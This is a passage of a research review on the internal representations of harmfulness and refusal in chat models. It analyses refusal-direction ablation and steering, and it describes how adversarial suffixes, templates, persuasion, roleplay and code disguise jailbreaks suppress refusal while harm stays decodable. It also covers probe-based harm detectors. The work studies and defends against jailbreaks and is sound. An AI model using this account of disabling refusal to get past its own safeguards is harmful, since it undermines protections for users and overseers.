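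The cosine between two estimates of the same direction is a better standard. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated OLMo-3's refusal direction from separate halves of the prompts, the reliability was 0.99. If Llama 2's directions are anywhere near as stable, noise can't explain a cosine as low as 0.1, so its harmfulness and refusal directions differ. This is a modest finding, since nearly any two directions in the model would differ as much.

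### Variation with depth and between models

The cosine also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues computed it across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with no such peak in the middle. It rose modestly in layers 13 to 19 and more sharply at layer 28, the last.

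The peak in Llama-3.1 is close to the layers where steering was most effective in the related Llama 3 8B. In that model, Zhao and colleagues got the most refusals of harmless requests by adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 (94 percent refused) and the refusal direction at layer 11 (100 percent). The two directions may therefore be least distinct in the layers where they most affect refusal. Their wide separation in later layers is less informative about what leads to a refusal, because the outcome may already be largely determined by then.

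Chua and colleagues computed both prompt-side directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. A low cosine between them therefore shows that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts has a different direction after the template tokens, but not that this later direction represents refusal, since the model might have re-encoded the same information about harm.

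Their comparison of replies is a better test because the two contrasts differ in content but use the same token positions. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. The harmfulness direction was the average for harmful answers minus the average for benign answers, and the refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers.

| Cosine between harm and refusal in replies | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
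|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.69 |

One contrast adds the average for harmful answers and the other subtracts it, which on its own would make the cosine negative. The positive values therefore suggest real overlap, especially in Qwen's late layers.

Chua and colleagues extended the analysis to Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B, for a total of five model families. They report that harm and refusal separate in the replies of all five, and that each concept's direction in the prompt stays positively aligned with its direction in the reply. Separation within the prompt was cleanest in Llama and Gemma, with more overlap in Mistral and Qwen.

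This replication is weaker than it sounds because each model contributed one layer, and the researchers chose that layer using the score

$$\left(1-|\cos(v_h,v_r)|\right)\left(1-|\cos(v_h',v_r')|\right)|\cos(v_h,v_h')|\,|\cos(v_r,v_r')|,$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt and $v_h'$ and $v_r'$ are those in the reply. A layer scores highly if it has the properties that the replication was meant to find. The summary also fits poorly with the detailed results for Qwen, which had low cosines in the prompt and a high one in late-layer replies. The safer conclusion is that each family has some layer where the directions are fairly distinct.

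The depth pattern seems to hold in a larger model. When Chua and colleagues plotted the layer score against relative depth, the curves for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 overlapped.

### Variation with token position

GPT-OSS-20B gives two cosines that seem to contradict each other. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction further downstream. With both directions taken at the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977. (The second value is standardized, meaning that each coordinate was first divided by its standard deviation so that a few highly variable ones would not dominate.)

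Both values can be correct because a refusal direction depends on where researchers compute it. Suppose that activations at the instruction token contain information about harm and none about refusal. Let harmful requests have activation $v$ and harmless ones 0. If 90 percent of the refused requests are harmful and 10 percent of the accepted ones are, the "refusal direction" at this token is

$$0.9v - 0.1v = 0.8v.$$

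This vector has a cosine of exactly 1 with the harm direction, even though the model represents no refusal at this position, because sorting the prompts by refusal only sorts them, imperfectly, by harm. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the two contrasts overlap and that the result is close to tautological.

The high value is therefore compatible with separate representations, but it isn't evidence for them. It also doesn't show whether the instruction token carries any information about refusal. Testing that would require a set in which equal shares of the refused and accepted requests are harmful. The low value is evidence that the directions at two positions differ, though chance levels are as uncertain here as in Llama 2.

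In the reasoning GPT-OSS writes before answering, the cosine between the refusal and harm directions was 0.57, or 0.49 when standardized. The two directions overlap less there than at the instruction token, but still considerably.

### Harm directions for different categories

The harmfulness direction described so far is a single vector computed from a mixture of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues also computed separate directions for each category in CatQA, a dataset that sorts harmful requests by type of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for the category covering hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions.

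Part of a cosine of 0.6 could come from the subtraction rather than from a common core of harmfulness. Suppose researchers subtract the same harmless average $C$ from two harmful averages, $A$ and $B$. Even if $A$, $B$ and $C$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, the shared $-C$ gives $A-C$ and $B-C$ a cosine of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues' category directions would have this problem if they used the same harmless requests for every category.

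The gap between 0.6 and 0.89 is more informative, since a shared baseline would affect both numbers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model represents kinds of harm in detail but represents refusal in much the same way for all of them. A simpler explanation may be that the last instruction token retains more of a request's topic than the last template token does. Directions for different topics would then look more alike at the template token, regardless of what they represented.

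Steering gives some evidence that the differences matter. Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence in the reply inversion task, where "No" means the request is harmless, and subtracted various harm directions.

| Harm direction subtracted | "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
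| Political campaigning | 32% |

The direction for adult content worked as well as the matching one, so the categories are not entirely separate. But the average direction failed on nearly half the requests. If a general harm component exists, subtracting it was not enough to change the model's answer in those cases. These results have no random-direction controls, so they are open to the same doubts as the other steering results.

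Category differences also affect harm detection. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the harm score from Qwen2 detected 21.5 percent of sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from that category (they suggest about 50), it detected 94.1 percent. Llama 2's score detected 82.3 percent without the extra examples, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its harm directions being more alike across categories. But Llama 2's score may just label more text harmful, since it correctly labeled only 35.3 percent of safe messages on another dataset, ToxicChat.

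Harmfulness is therefore more accurately described as a family of related directions than as a single one. A direction computed from a mixed dataset is an average that depends on which harms the dataset contains. Even if that average has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction, the directions for some categories of harm may not.

### More than one refusal direction

Refusal, too, involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They also required that removing the vector leave the model's replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

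They then looked for regions of such vectors, called refusal cones. A cone contains every combination, with zero or positive weights, of several basis vectors at right angles to each other. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one from the model. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

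*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Most of these directions were computed by subtracting the same pool of benign prompts, so the shared baseline could account for much of that similarity. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a cosine of 0.25 in Gemma-2-9B between the directions for refusing harmful requests and refusing requests about the model itself.

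*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) directly compared the activations of refused prompts, using 213 matched sets of four prompts in six models. At every layer, activations at the final prompt token were less similar between knowledge-based and safety-based refusals than between the matched control prompts. This is evidence against a single refusal state that overrides the reason for refusing, but the two kinds of refusal could still share a component.

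Interventions provide evidence for both a shared component and components specific to particular kinds of refusal. The similar effects of steering along the 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* are weak evidence for a shared component, because the steering in Gemma was strong enough to make the model refuse at least 92 percent of requests, harmful or benign, leaving little room for differences. Removing directions gave clearer results. Without a safety direction, the models made few safety refusals but still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the non-safety requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal had a much broader effect, reversing about 70 to 87 percent of refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* likewise found that removing either of its two directions mainly reduced the matching kind of refusal.

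These results make a low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions harder to interpret. If refusal directions can be at right angles to each other, the harmfulness direction could be at a right angle to the usual refusal direction and still be a refusal direction. Since adding either direction makes models refuse, the evidence that one of them represents harmfulness has to come from mismatched prompts and reply inversion.

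Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that directions at right angles can affect each other. If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, removing $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that layer:

$$r^\top\left(x - vv^\top x\right) = r^\top x.$$

Later layers can still use $v$ when they compute what to add along $r$. In experiments, removing either of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

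They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly passed, and removing more of them at once from Gemma 2 2B produced more harmful answers. The researchers caution that the directions may not correspond to fully distinct mechanisms, because they optimized every direction toward the same target replies.

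Harmfulness and refusal should fail this test if the model uses its harm judgment to decide whether to refuse. Removing the harmfulness direction from the request's tokens should then weaken the refusal direction at the last template token. Removing the refusal direction at that last token cannot affect the harmfulness direction at the request's tokens, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Complete independence would be a stronger form of separation than a low cosine similarity, but it would also mean that the model's refusals did not depend on that representation of harm.

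## What jailbreaks do to harm recognition

A jailbreak could work by disguising a request so that the model no longer recognizes it as harmful, or by preventing a refusal even though the model still recognizes the harm.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a successful jailbreak prompt could resemble a harmless request at the last template token even if the model had recognized the harm. That token mainly reflects refusal, and the model accepts both kinds of prompt. Earlier studies had found this resemblance, and some researchers took it to mean that the model had classified the jailbreak prompts as harmless. The last instruction token is a better place to check whether the model recognizes harm.

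### Harm and refusal scores under attack

Zhao and colleagues computed their harm and refusal scores for three types of jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes add text after the request, templates place the request inside a longer ready-made prompt, and persuasion rewords the request to sound legitimate.

Suffixes and templates generally produced negative refusal scores, but the prompts' harm scores often stayed high. Some persuasive prompts, by contrast, had negative harm scores.

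Zhao and colleagues used Latent Guard, their harm-score detector, to measure how often this happened. It labels a prompt harmful if the score is above zero. It needs no second model, and the score is available before the chat model generates any text. For comparison, they also ran the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on the same prompts. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that each detector labeled harmful.

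| Model attacked | Detector | Suffixes | Templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 50.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 91.4% | 17.8% |

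The suffix results fit the claim that harm stays decodable while refusal disappears. The last instruction token comes at the end of the suffix, so the suffix could have changed the harm score, but at least 91 percent of the scores stayed positive in each model.

Templates gave the same result in the two Llama models but not in Qwen2, where nearly half of the successful template prompts scored as harmless. Llama Guard 3 labeled 91.4 percent of those prompts harmful, so the harm was still recognizable in the text, and Qwen2 may have failed to detect it in many of them.

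The case is weakest for persuasion, since most of the persuasive prompts that worked on Llama 2 scored as harmless. Latent Guard still labeled far more of them harmful than Llama Guard 3 did, which suggests that the chat models' activations sometimes contained information that the dedicated classifier missed. But a low harm score may be accurate if the persuasive version asks for something milder than the original request.

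A model can also fail to recognize harm in a plainly worded request. Qwen2's harm score was positive, indicating harm, for only 54.6 percent of the plainly worded harmful requests that it accepted, almost the same as the 53.5 percent for accepted requests that used jailbreak templates. Compliance alone is therefore poor evidence that a model recognized the harm and ignored it.

These rates cover only attacks that succeeded. If a weaker harm judgment makes refusal less likely, low harm scores will be more common among successful attacks than among failed ones. The rates would then understate how often harm remains decodable across all attempts. Comparing successful and failed versions of the same attack would show whether the harm score helps predict the outcome.

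A more serious gap is the lack of a control that puts the same suffix or template around a harmless request and checks that the score turns negative. Without this control, a positive score might come from the attack text rather than the request. A template can contain crude or aggressive language, and an adversarial suffix is unlike almost anything in the prompts used to compute the centers. This possibility matters most for Llama 2, whose harm score also labeled many safe messages harmful outside its training domain.

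### Comparing harmful and harmless requests in the same framing

A larger survey of attacks has a similar weakness. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied nine attacks on five open-weight models to build a defense. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracted the activations at the last token, and extracted the main direction of the differences. They then repeated this with jailbreak prompts in place of the plain harmful ones. The two directions were similar, and the researchers concluded that models recognize a "toxic concept" in both kinds of prompt.

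They also compared jailbreak prompts with plain harmful prompts and found another direction, which they call the "jailbreak concept". The vocabulary tokens most aligned with it included words of agreement such as "sure" and "yes". They argue that a jailbreak adds this concept, which overrides the toxic one and turns a refusal into compliance.

The similarity between the two toxic directions is weaker evidence than it appears. Both contrasts subtract harmless prompts, and that shared baseline alone would make the directions look alike. The random pairs also differed in topic and length, and the jailbreak prompts contained framing that the harmless prompts lacked. Refusal tends to dominate at the last token of the prompt, so that token is a poor position for isolating harm.

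Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the toxic direction and weakened the jailbreak direction whenever their detector flagged a prompt. This cut the average success rate of the attacks from 61 to 2 percent. The method is useful as a defense, but it changes both directions together, so the result can't show that the attacks had worked by overriding a harm judgment.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and places both in identical roleplay framing. Because the framing is the same, any difference in activations must come from the request.

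The experiments used requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and four versions of a roleplay framing. Four chat models refused between 41 and 99.4 percent of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark. With roleplay, average refusal rates fell to between 0 and 10.4 percent.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests survived the framing. Let $r$ be the average activation for the harmful requests minus the average for their counterparts, without roleplay, and let $\delta$ be the same difference with roleplay. The surviving share is

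$$\rho = \frac{\delta\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. The researchers computed $\rho$ once over the request's tokens and once over the template tokens just before the reply. Three of the models still refused some requests under roleplay, so the researchers could compare requests where the framing had removed the refusal with requests where it had not. The figures below are for AdvBench, in the later layers.

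| Where the contrast is measured | Roleplay removed the refusal | The model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the request | 0.75–0.80 | Not compared here |
| Template tokens before the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

Most of the contrast therefore remained at the request even when the model complied, but little of it remained just before the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". Automatically generated roleplay prompts produced a similar pattern.

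Gemma 2 9B gives the cleanest comparison because its template does not accept a system message. For the other models, the plain prompts included a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, so the roleplay was not the only difference between them. Gemma's AdvBench values of $\rho$ were 0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the reply. The contrast kept about 95 percent of its original length at the request and 25 percent before the reply. Dividing $\rho$ by the length ratio gives a rough cosine with the original contrast of about 0.85 at the request and 0.46 before the reply, so the later contrast had changed direction as well as shrunk.

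The value at the request is high partly for mechanical reasons. An attack that acts only after the prompt cannot change the prompt's harm signal, as Kwon (2026) notes in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, so the signal's survival proves little. Roleplay framing does change the prompt, but part of it comes after the request, and information in these models flows only forward. That part could alter the activations just before the reply, but not those at the request's tokens. The more informative result is that the text before the request could have weakened the contrast and mostly did not.

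The low value before the reply may largely reflect the absence of refusal. Without roleplay, the model refused the harmful request and would usually answer its harmless counterpart, so the original contrast at the template tokens mixed harm with refusal. With roleplay, the model answers both, so any part of the contrast that came from refusal should disappear. If those tokens mainly represent the coming refusal, a value near 0.1 is expected and is largely another measure of the model's compliance.

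The weak contrast in cases where the models still refused is harder to explain. A value of 0.26 to 0.30 means that roughly 70 percent of the contrast was gone. The framing may have made the harmless versions look more suspicious, which would also shrink the contrast. The models seldom refused under roleplay, so these groups were small and their averages may be unreliable.

Chowdhury and colleagues also intervened at the template tokens. Adding back the missing contrast restored refusal, in some settings for every request in the group, but they tested this on the same requests they had used to compute the contrast. In a separate experiment on held-out requests, they shifted the activations toward the average for prompts without one part of the framing. This increased refusals of harmful requests, but also of their harmless counterparts, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma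 for the harmless ones. The activations before the reply clearly influence refusal, but these edits made the models refuse more in general instead of restoring selective refusal.

The study's measure is an average over a group, so a value of 0.8 doesn't show that every harmful request stayed distinguishable. Also, nobody independently checked the harmless counterparts. The researchers later found two faulty pairs in AdvBench, including one in which the supposedly harmless request was still harmful.

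### Different attacks, different patterns

Chua and colleagues compared attacks from three families on Llama-3.1-8B, one from each: persona framing, rewording and disguise as code. They projected the activations of successful jailbreak prompts onto the harmfulness and refusal directions at layer 27, where the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

| Attack | Harmfulness direction in the prompt | Refusal direction in the prompt |
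|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewording | Negative | Active |
| Disguise as code | Close to benign prompts | Close to benign prompts |

The result for persona framing matches what Chowdhury and colleagues found for roleplay, and the loss of the harm signal under rewording resembles what Zhao and colleagues found for persuasion. When the request was disguised as code, neither signal appeared, and the request looked like an ordinary benign prompt at both positions. There is therefore no sign that the model recognized the harm before it began to answer.

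The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less clear. Prompts disguised as code again looked benign, but Chua and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of rewording. In one, both persona framing and rewording have moderate to high projections on the harmfulness and refusal directions. In the other, rewording pushes the harmfulness projection below zero in both models. If the first account is right, the contrast between persona framing and rewording holds only for Llama.

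Even in Llama, the negative harm signal may have little to do with how the model judges the request. The signal appeared in nearly every layer and was strongest in the first few and the last few. In the first few layers, the vector at the last instruction token probably reflects little beyond that token and its immediate context, so a strong signal there suggests a difference in wording or punctuation. The harmfulness direction came from contrasting AdvBench requests with ordinary chat messages, and a politely reworded request may resemble the chat messages in style. Chua and colleagues similarly suggest that the rewritten prompts look like educational or safety-minded text.

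The refusal result is more puzzling. If an active refusal direction makes the model refuse, rewording should have failed, but the plotted prompts were all successful jailbreaks. The result also conflicts with the statement in the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt.

The refusal direction may be mislabeled. It comes from contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, not refused with accepted ones, so it may partly represent harm. If so, an active signal would mean that the model detected something harmful about the reworded request, but at a later token than expected. Harm would then be visible after the template tokens and not before them, which is the reverse of how the two positions are usually interpreted.

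The layer may matter as well, because a signal at layer 27 of 32 may come too late to affect the reply. A reworded prompt might also activate the direction too weakly to cause a refusal. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other. A first step would be to strengthen and weaken the direction on reworded prompts and see whether the replies change.

### Harm signals while the model writes its answer

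A model that fails to recognize harm in a prompt might still recognize it in its own reply. To test this, Chua and colleagues projected the replies to successful jailbreaks onto the reply-side harmfulness and refusal directions.

The harm signal returned in the answers. Answers obtained through persona framing and rewording had strong projections on both reply directions and clustered with other harmful answers. Answers to requests disguised as code had weaker projections but were still distinct from benign answers. Qwen showed a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that a model recognizes harmful content while generating it, even if it failed to recognize the prompt as harmful. They believe the refusal signal also returns, but too late to change the course of the answer.

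The activations contain information that separates these answers from benign ones, but this may not amount to recognizing harm. Almost any text about a harmful subject might produce the same signal, including a news report about a bombing or advice on what to do after finding a suspicious package. In the paper's examples of the replies used to compute the harmfulness direction, the harmful answer begins to explain how to make a bomb and the benign answer recommends books on Roman history, so the two differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness.

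The cosines between the two reply directions give this objection some force. Let $H$, $B$ and $R$ be the average activations for harmful answers, benign answers and refusals. The harmfulness direction is $H-B$ and the refusal direction is $R-H$. Their cosine was positive in both models at layers 12 and 27, which means that

$$(R-H)\cdot(H-B) > 0, \quad\text{and so}\quad R\cdot(H-B) > H\cdot(H-B).$$

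On average, refusals lie further along the harmfulness direction than harmful answers do. The paper's example of a refusal is a single sentence that declines to help and contains no harmful content, so the direction can't simply measure how harmful the text is. It might reflect that the conversation concerns something harmful, which would be true of both refusals and harmful answers.

The same inequality changes the interpretation of the refusal signal. Rearranging it gives

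$$H\cdot(R-H) > B\cdot(R-H),$$

so the average harmful answer also lies further along the refusal direction than the average benign answer. A jailbroken answer that resembles other harmful answers should therefore show some refusal signal, even if the model had no tendency to refuse at that point. There is no need to suppose that a refusal formed and came too late. One qualification is that Chua and colleagues obtained their harmful answers by removing the model's refusal direction, which may have influenced the averages.

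The choice of token also makes the signal look stronger. Chua and colleagues plotted each category of reply at the token where its projection peaked, because different attacks show the signals at different points. They did the same for benign replies, so the comparison is not one-sided, but the plots don't show how long a signal lasts or how strong it is in a typical part of the answer. Answers to requests disguised as code had negative refusal projections in the later layers of Llama, although the plot for layer 27 shows weak activation.

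A better test would include acceptable replies on the same dangerous subjects, such as safety advice or historical accounts. If harmful answers still had a stronger signal than these, the subject alone could not explain the difference. Researchers could also have the model read a harmful answer written by someone else. An equally strong signal would suggest that it reflects the content of the text, regardless of whether the model is writing it.

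What models write provides some more direct evidence. Qin and colleagues (2026), cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, found that models under roleplay sometimes complied even though their written reasoning acknowledged the safety risks. Such an acknowledgment is easier to interpret than a projection, although written reasoning may not describe what determined the answer.

Some jailbreaks, most clearly adversarial suffixes and roleplay, can stop a model from refusing even though harm can still be decoded from its activations at or near the request. Persuasive rewording often weakens the prompt's harm signal, and disguising the request as code seems to prevent that signal from forming. For those attacks, it remains plausible that the model complies because it fails to recognize the harm.

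## Whether the decoded signal is harmfulness or surface wording

The signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may reflect their wording. In public datasets, harmful requests contain words such as "bomb" and "hack", and each dataset has its own sentence patterns. A probe trained on these datasets could sort requests almost perfectly without detecting harm.

Two nearly identical requests help tell these possibilities apart. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) changes "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", which keeps the sentence pattern but removes the harm. The table adds three more requests and gives the label a probe would assign to each, depending on what it had learned to detect.

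| Request | Probe detects harm | Probe detects sentence patterns | Probe detects alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How to make a bomb" | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| "How to make a bread" | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| "Please walk me through baking bread" | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| "Please walk me through building a bomb" | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |
| "How to kill a Python process" | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |

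### Probes on unfamiliar and rewritten requests

Wang and colleagues trained probes on activations from the last token and last layer, each to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless one. Accuracy was above 98 percent on new prompts from the same two datasets.

They then tested the probes on other datasets. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the share of prompts the probes labeled correctly for two of the seven models.

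| Model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0% | 1.2% |

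A probe with low accuracy may still retain some information about harm, because it might score unfamiliar harmful requests just below its threshold but above the harmless ones. The Dolly results rule this out in the worst cases. The Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged about 10 percent of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones.

The grammar of the training data may explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe that labeled questions harmful and commands harmless would do well in training and then miss most of AdvBench.

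Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short phrases occur in each dataset. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was usually above 95. Wording is therefore enough to separate these datasets, but that doesn't show that the probes rely on it. The comparison also covered only prompts from the training datasets.

The bread example comes from a more direct test. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each request with harmless words of similar sound or form, while keeping the grammar and length. The probes labeled at least 98.6 percent of the original requests correctly, but they flagged 63 to 92 percent of the harmless rewrites as harmful.

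These figures assume that "harmless" was the correct label for a rewrite. The paper is inconsistent about this. In one passage, the researchers predict that a probe that detected harm would score lower on the rewrites, which makes sense only if the rewrites kept the label "harmful". But their conclusion and next experiment require the label "harmless".

In the next experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their sentence patterns. The probes' accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent, which suggests the original patterns had caused the false alarms. However, the probes also tended to label unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, so they might have labeled almost any paraphrase harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have tested this.

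The probes flagged as harmful 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's harmless but alarmingly worded questions. Wang and colleagues concluded that probes mainly learn sentence patterns and trigger words. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewrites, so the problem was not specific to one type of classifier.

### What a failed probe shows about the model

These experiments are strong evidence that the probes learned wording, but weaker evidence about what the model represents. Harm and wording predicted the training labels equally well, so a probe could have learned wording even if the activations represented harm perfectly.

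Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for harm and one for the wording typical of the harmful training set. The harmful training prompts are at (1,2) and the harmless ones at (0,0), so the two sets differ twice as much in wording as in harm. The difference in means is (1,2), and a probe that projects onto it scores the harmful prompts 5 and the harmless ones 0. With a threshold halfway between, at 2.5, the probe makes no training errors.

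| Request | Activation | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar wording | (1,2) | 5 | Harmful |
| Harmless, familiar wording ("make a bread") | (0,2) | 4 | Harmful |
| Harmful, unfamiliar wording | (1,0) | 1 | Harmless |

The probe makes both errors that Wang and colleagues found, even though the first coordinate perfectly separates harmful from harmless inputs. A probe trained on pairs like "bomb" and "bread" would have to use that coordinate.

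Wang and colleagues also think the models themselves understand harm. When they asked three of the models whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. But the reported results cover only Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where wording may be enough to get the right answer. The bread rewrites and XSTest would be a better test.

If narrow training data caused the failures, more varied data should reduce them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and ordinary prompts. He trained linear probes on 17 of them and tested the probes on the other, repeating this for each dataset. AUC is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it is 0.5 for a probe with no information. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when the training and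 test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new.

That is a clear drop, but Fomin's probe still detected 91 percent of AdvBench without training on it. The probes from Wang and colleagues detected 15 to 42 percent in the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in more than their training data, but it suggests that the near-zero scores came partly from training on a single pair of datasets.

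However, variety did not remove the influence of wording. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its activation with 89 percent accuracy. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, performance on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify the dataset therefore overlap with those that help detect attacks, so researchers can't simply delete them without weakening detection.

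The model's instructions also affect how well the signal can be decoded. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a line after each request telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of that line. This method raised AUC on new datasets by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B.

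Telling the model to choose between unexplained classes "A" and "B" helped about as much. Since that instruction has no attack vocabulary, David and Fomin argue that trigger words do not explain the improvement. But Wang and colleagues were concerned about trigger words in the user's request, which the instruction does not remove. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

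### Token position and the evidence from mismatched prompts

The results on XSTest appear to conflict. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged many of its harmless questions as harmful, while Zhao and colleagues found that the harmless questions that models refused mostly scored as harmless at the last instruction token.

Token position could explain the difference. If Wang and colleagues used a chat template, the last token they probed was the template's last token, where the refusal signal tends to dominate the harmfulness signal. Their probes may then have flagged XSTest questions because the models were about to refuse them. Neither study tested this explanation, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

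Wang and colleagues do not mention a chat template. If they didn't use one, the last token of the prompt is the last instruction token, and both studies read the same position. Refusal also can't easily explain the false alarms on the rewrites, since a chat model has little reason to refuse a request for a bread recipe. Probes on base models, which had no safety training, did about as badly on AdvBench (33 to 47 percent correct) as probes on chat models (34 to 43 percent).

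Fomin's results don't clearly favor either position. His probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 43 percent of HarmBench at the end of the user's message and 65 percent at the last template token. On a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, it detected 71 percent at the earlier position and 29 percent at the later one. Fomin places the earlier position immediately before the text that opens the model's turn, so it may be the marker that closes the user's turn rather than the last instruction token.

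The difference in training data is a more likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues included XSTest questions that the models had answered in their harmless center, while Wang and colleagues used only Alpaca or Dolly as harmless training data.

The same overlap weakens the evidence from mismatched prompts. At the last instruction token, both kinds of mismatched prompts resembled a center computed from prompts that shared datasets with them. These tests therefore distinguish the signal at that token from refusal, but not from the style of each dataset.

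Evidence from steering does not depend on how accurately a direction classifies prompts. In the reply inversion task, adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 more likely to say that a harmless request could cause harm. A direction that represented only a sentence pattern should not have this effect, but one that represented alarming vocabulary might. The lack of random-direction controls also limits this evidence.

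Matched pairs are a better way to rule out wording as the explanation. Reblitz-Richardson's harm direction, derived from requests with similar wording and opposite intent, still separated harmful from harmless requests well. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise matched harmful and harmless requests on topic and grammatical form. Some differences in vocabulary remain even in these pairs, because changing a request's meaning usually requires changing some of its words. But broad differences between datasets can't explain these results.

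### Latent Guard outside its training domain

The harm score also generalized poorly. Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard, the detector based on that score, on ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between users and AI systems. The last column averages the two accuracies, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Detector | Safe messages labeled correctly | Unsafe messages labeled correctly | Average |
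|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 35.3% | 72.7% | 54.0% |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 | 83.5% | 31.7% | 57.6% |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 80.1% | 34.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6% | 47.2% | 69.9% |

Qwen2's results on sexual content, described earlier, were typical of the categories in OpenAI's moderation dataset. With Qwen2 and Llama 3, Latent Guard initially detected 20 to 53 percent of the unsafe text in each category. After the researchers added a few harmful examples from the dataset, it detected 83 to 96 percent.

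Zhao and colleagues attribute the initial failure to a small and narrow training set. Harm directions vary by category, so the original examples may not have covered some kinds of harm. On this view, the models already represented the harm, and the detector needed only a few examples to find it.

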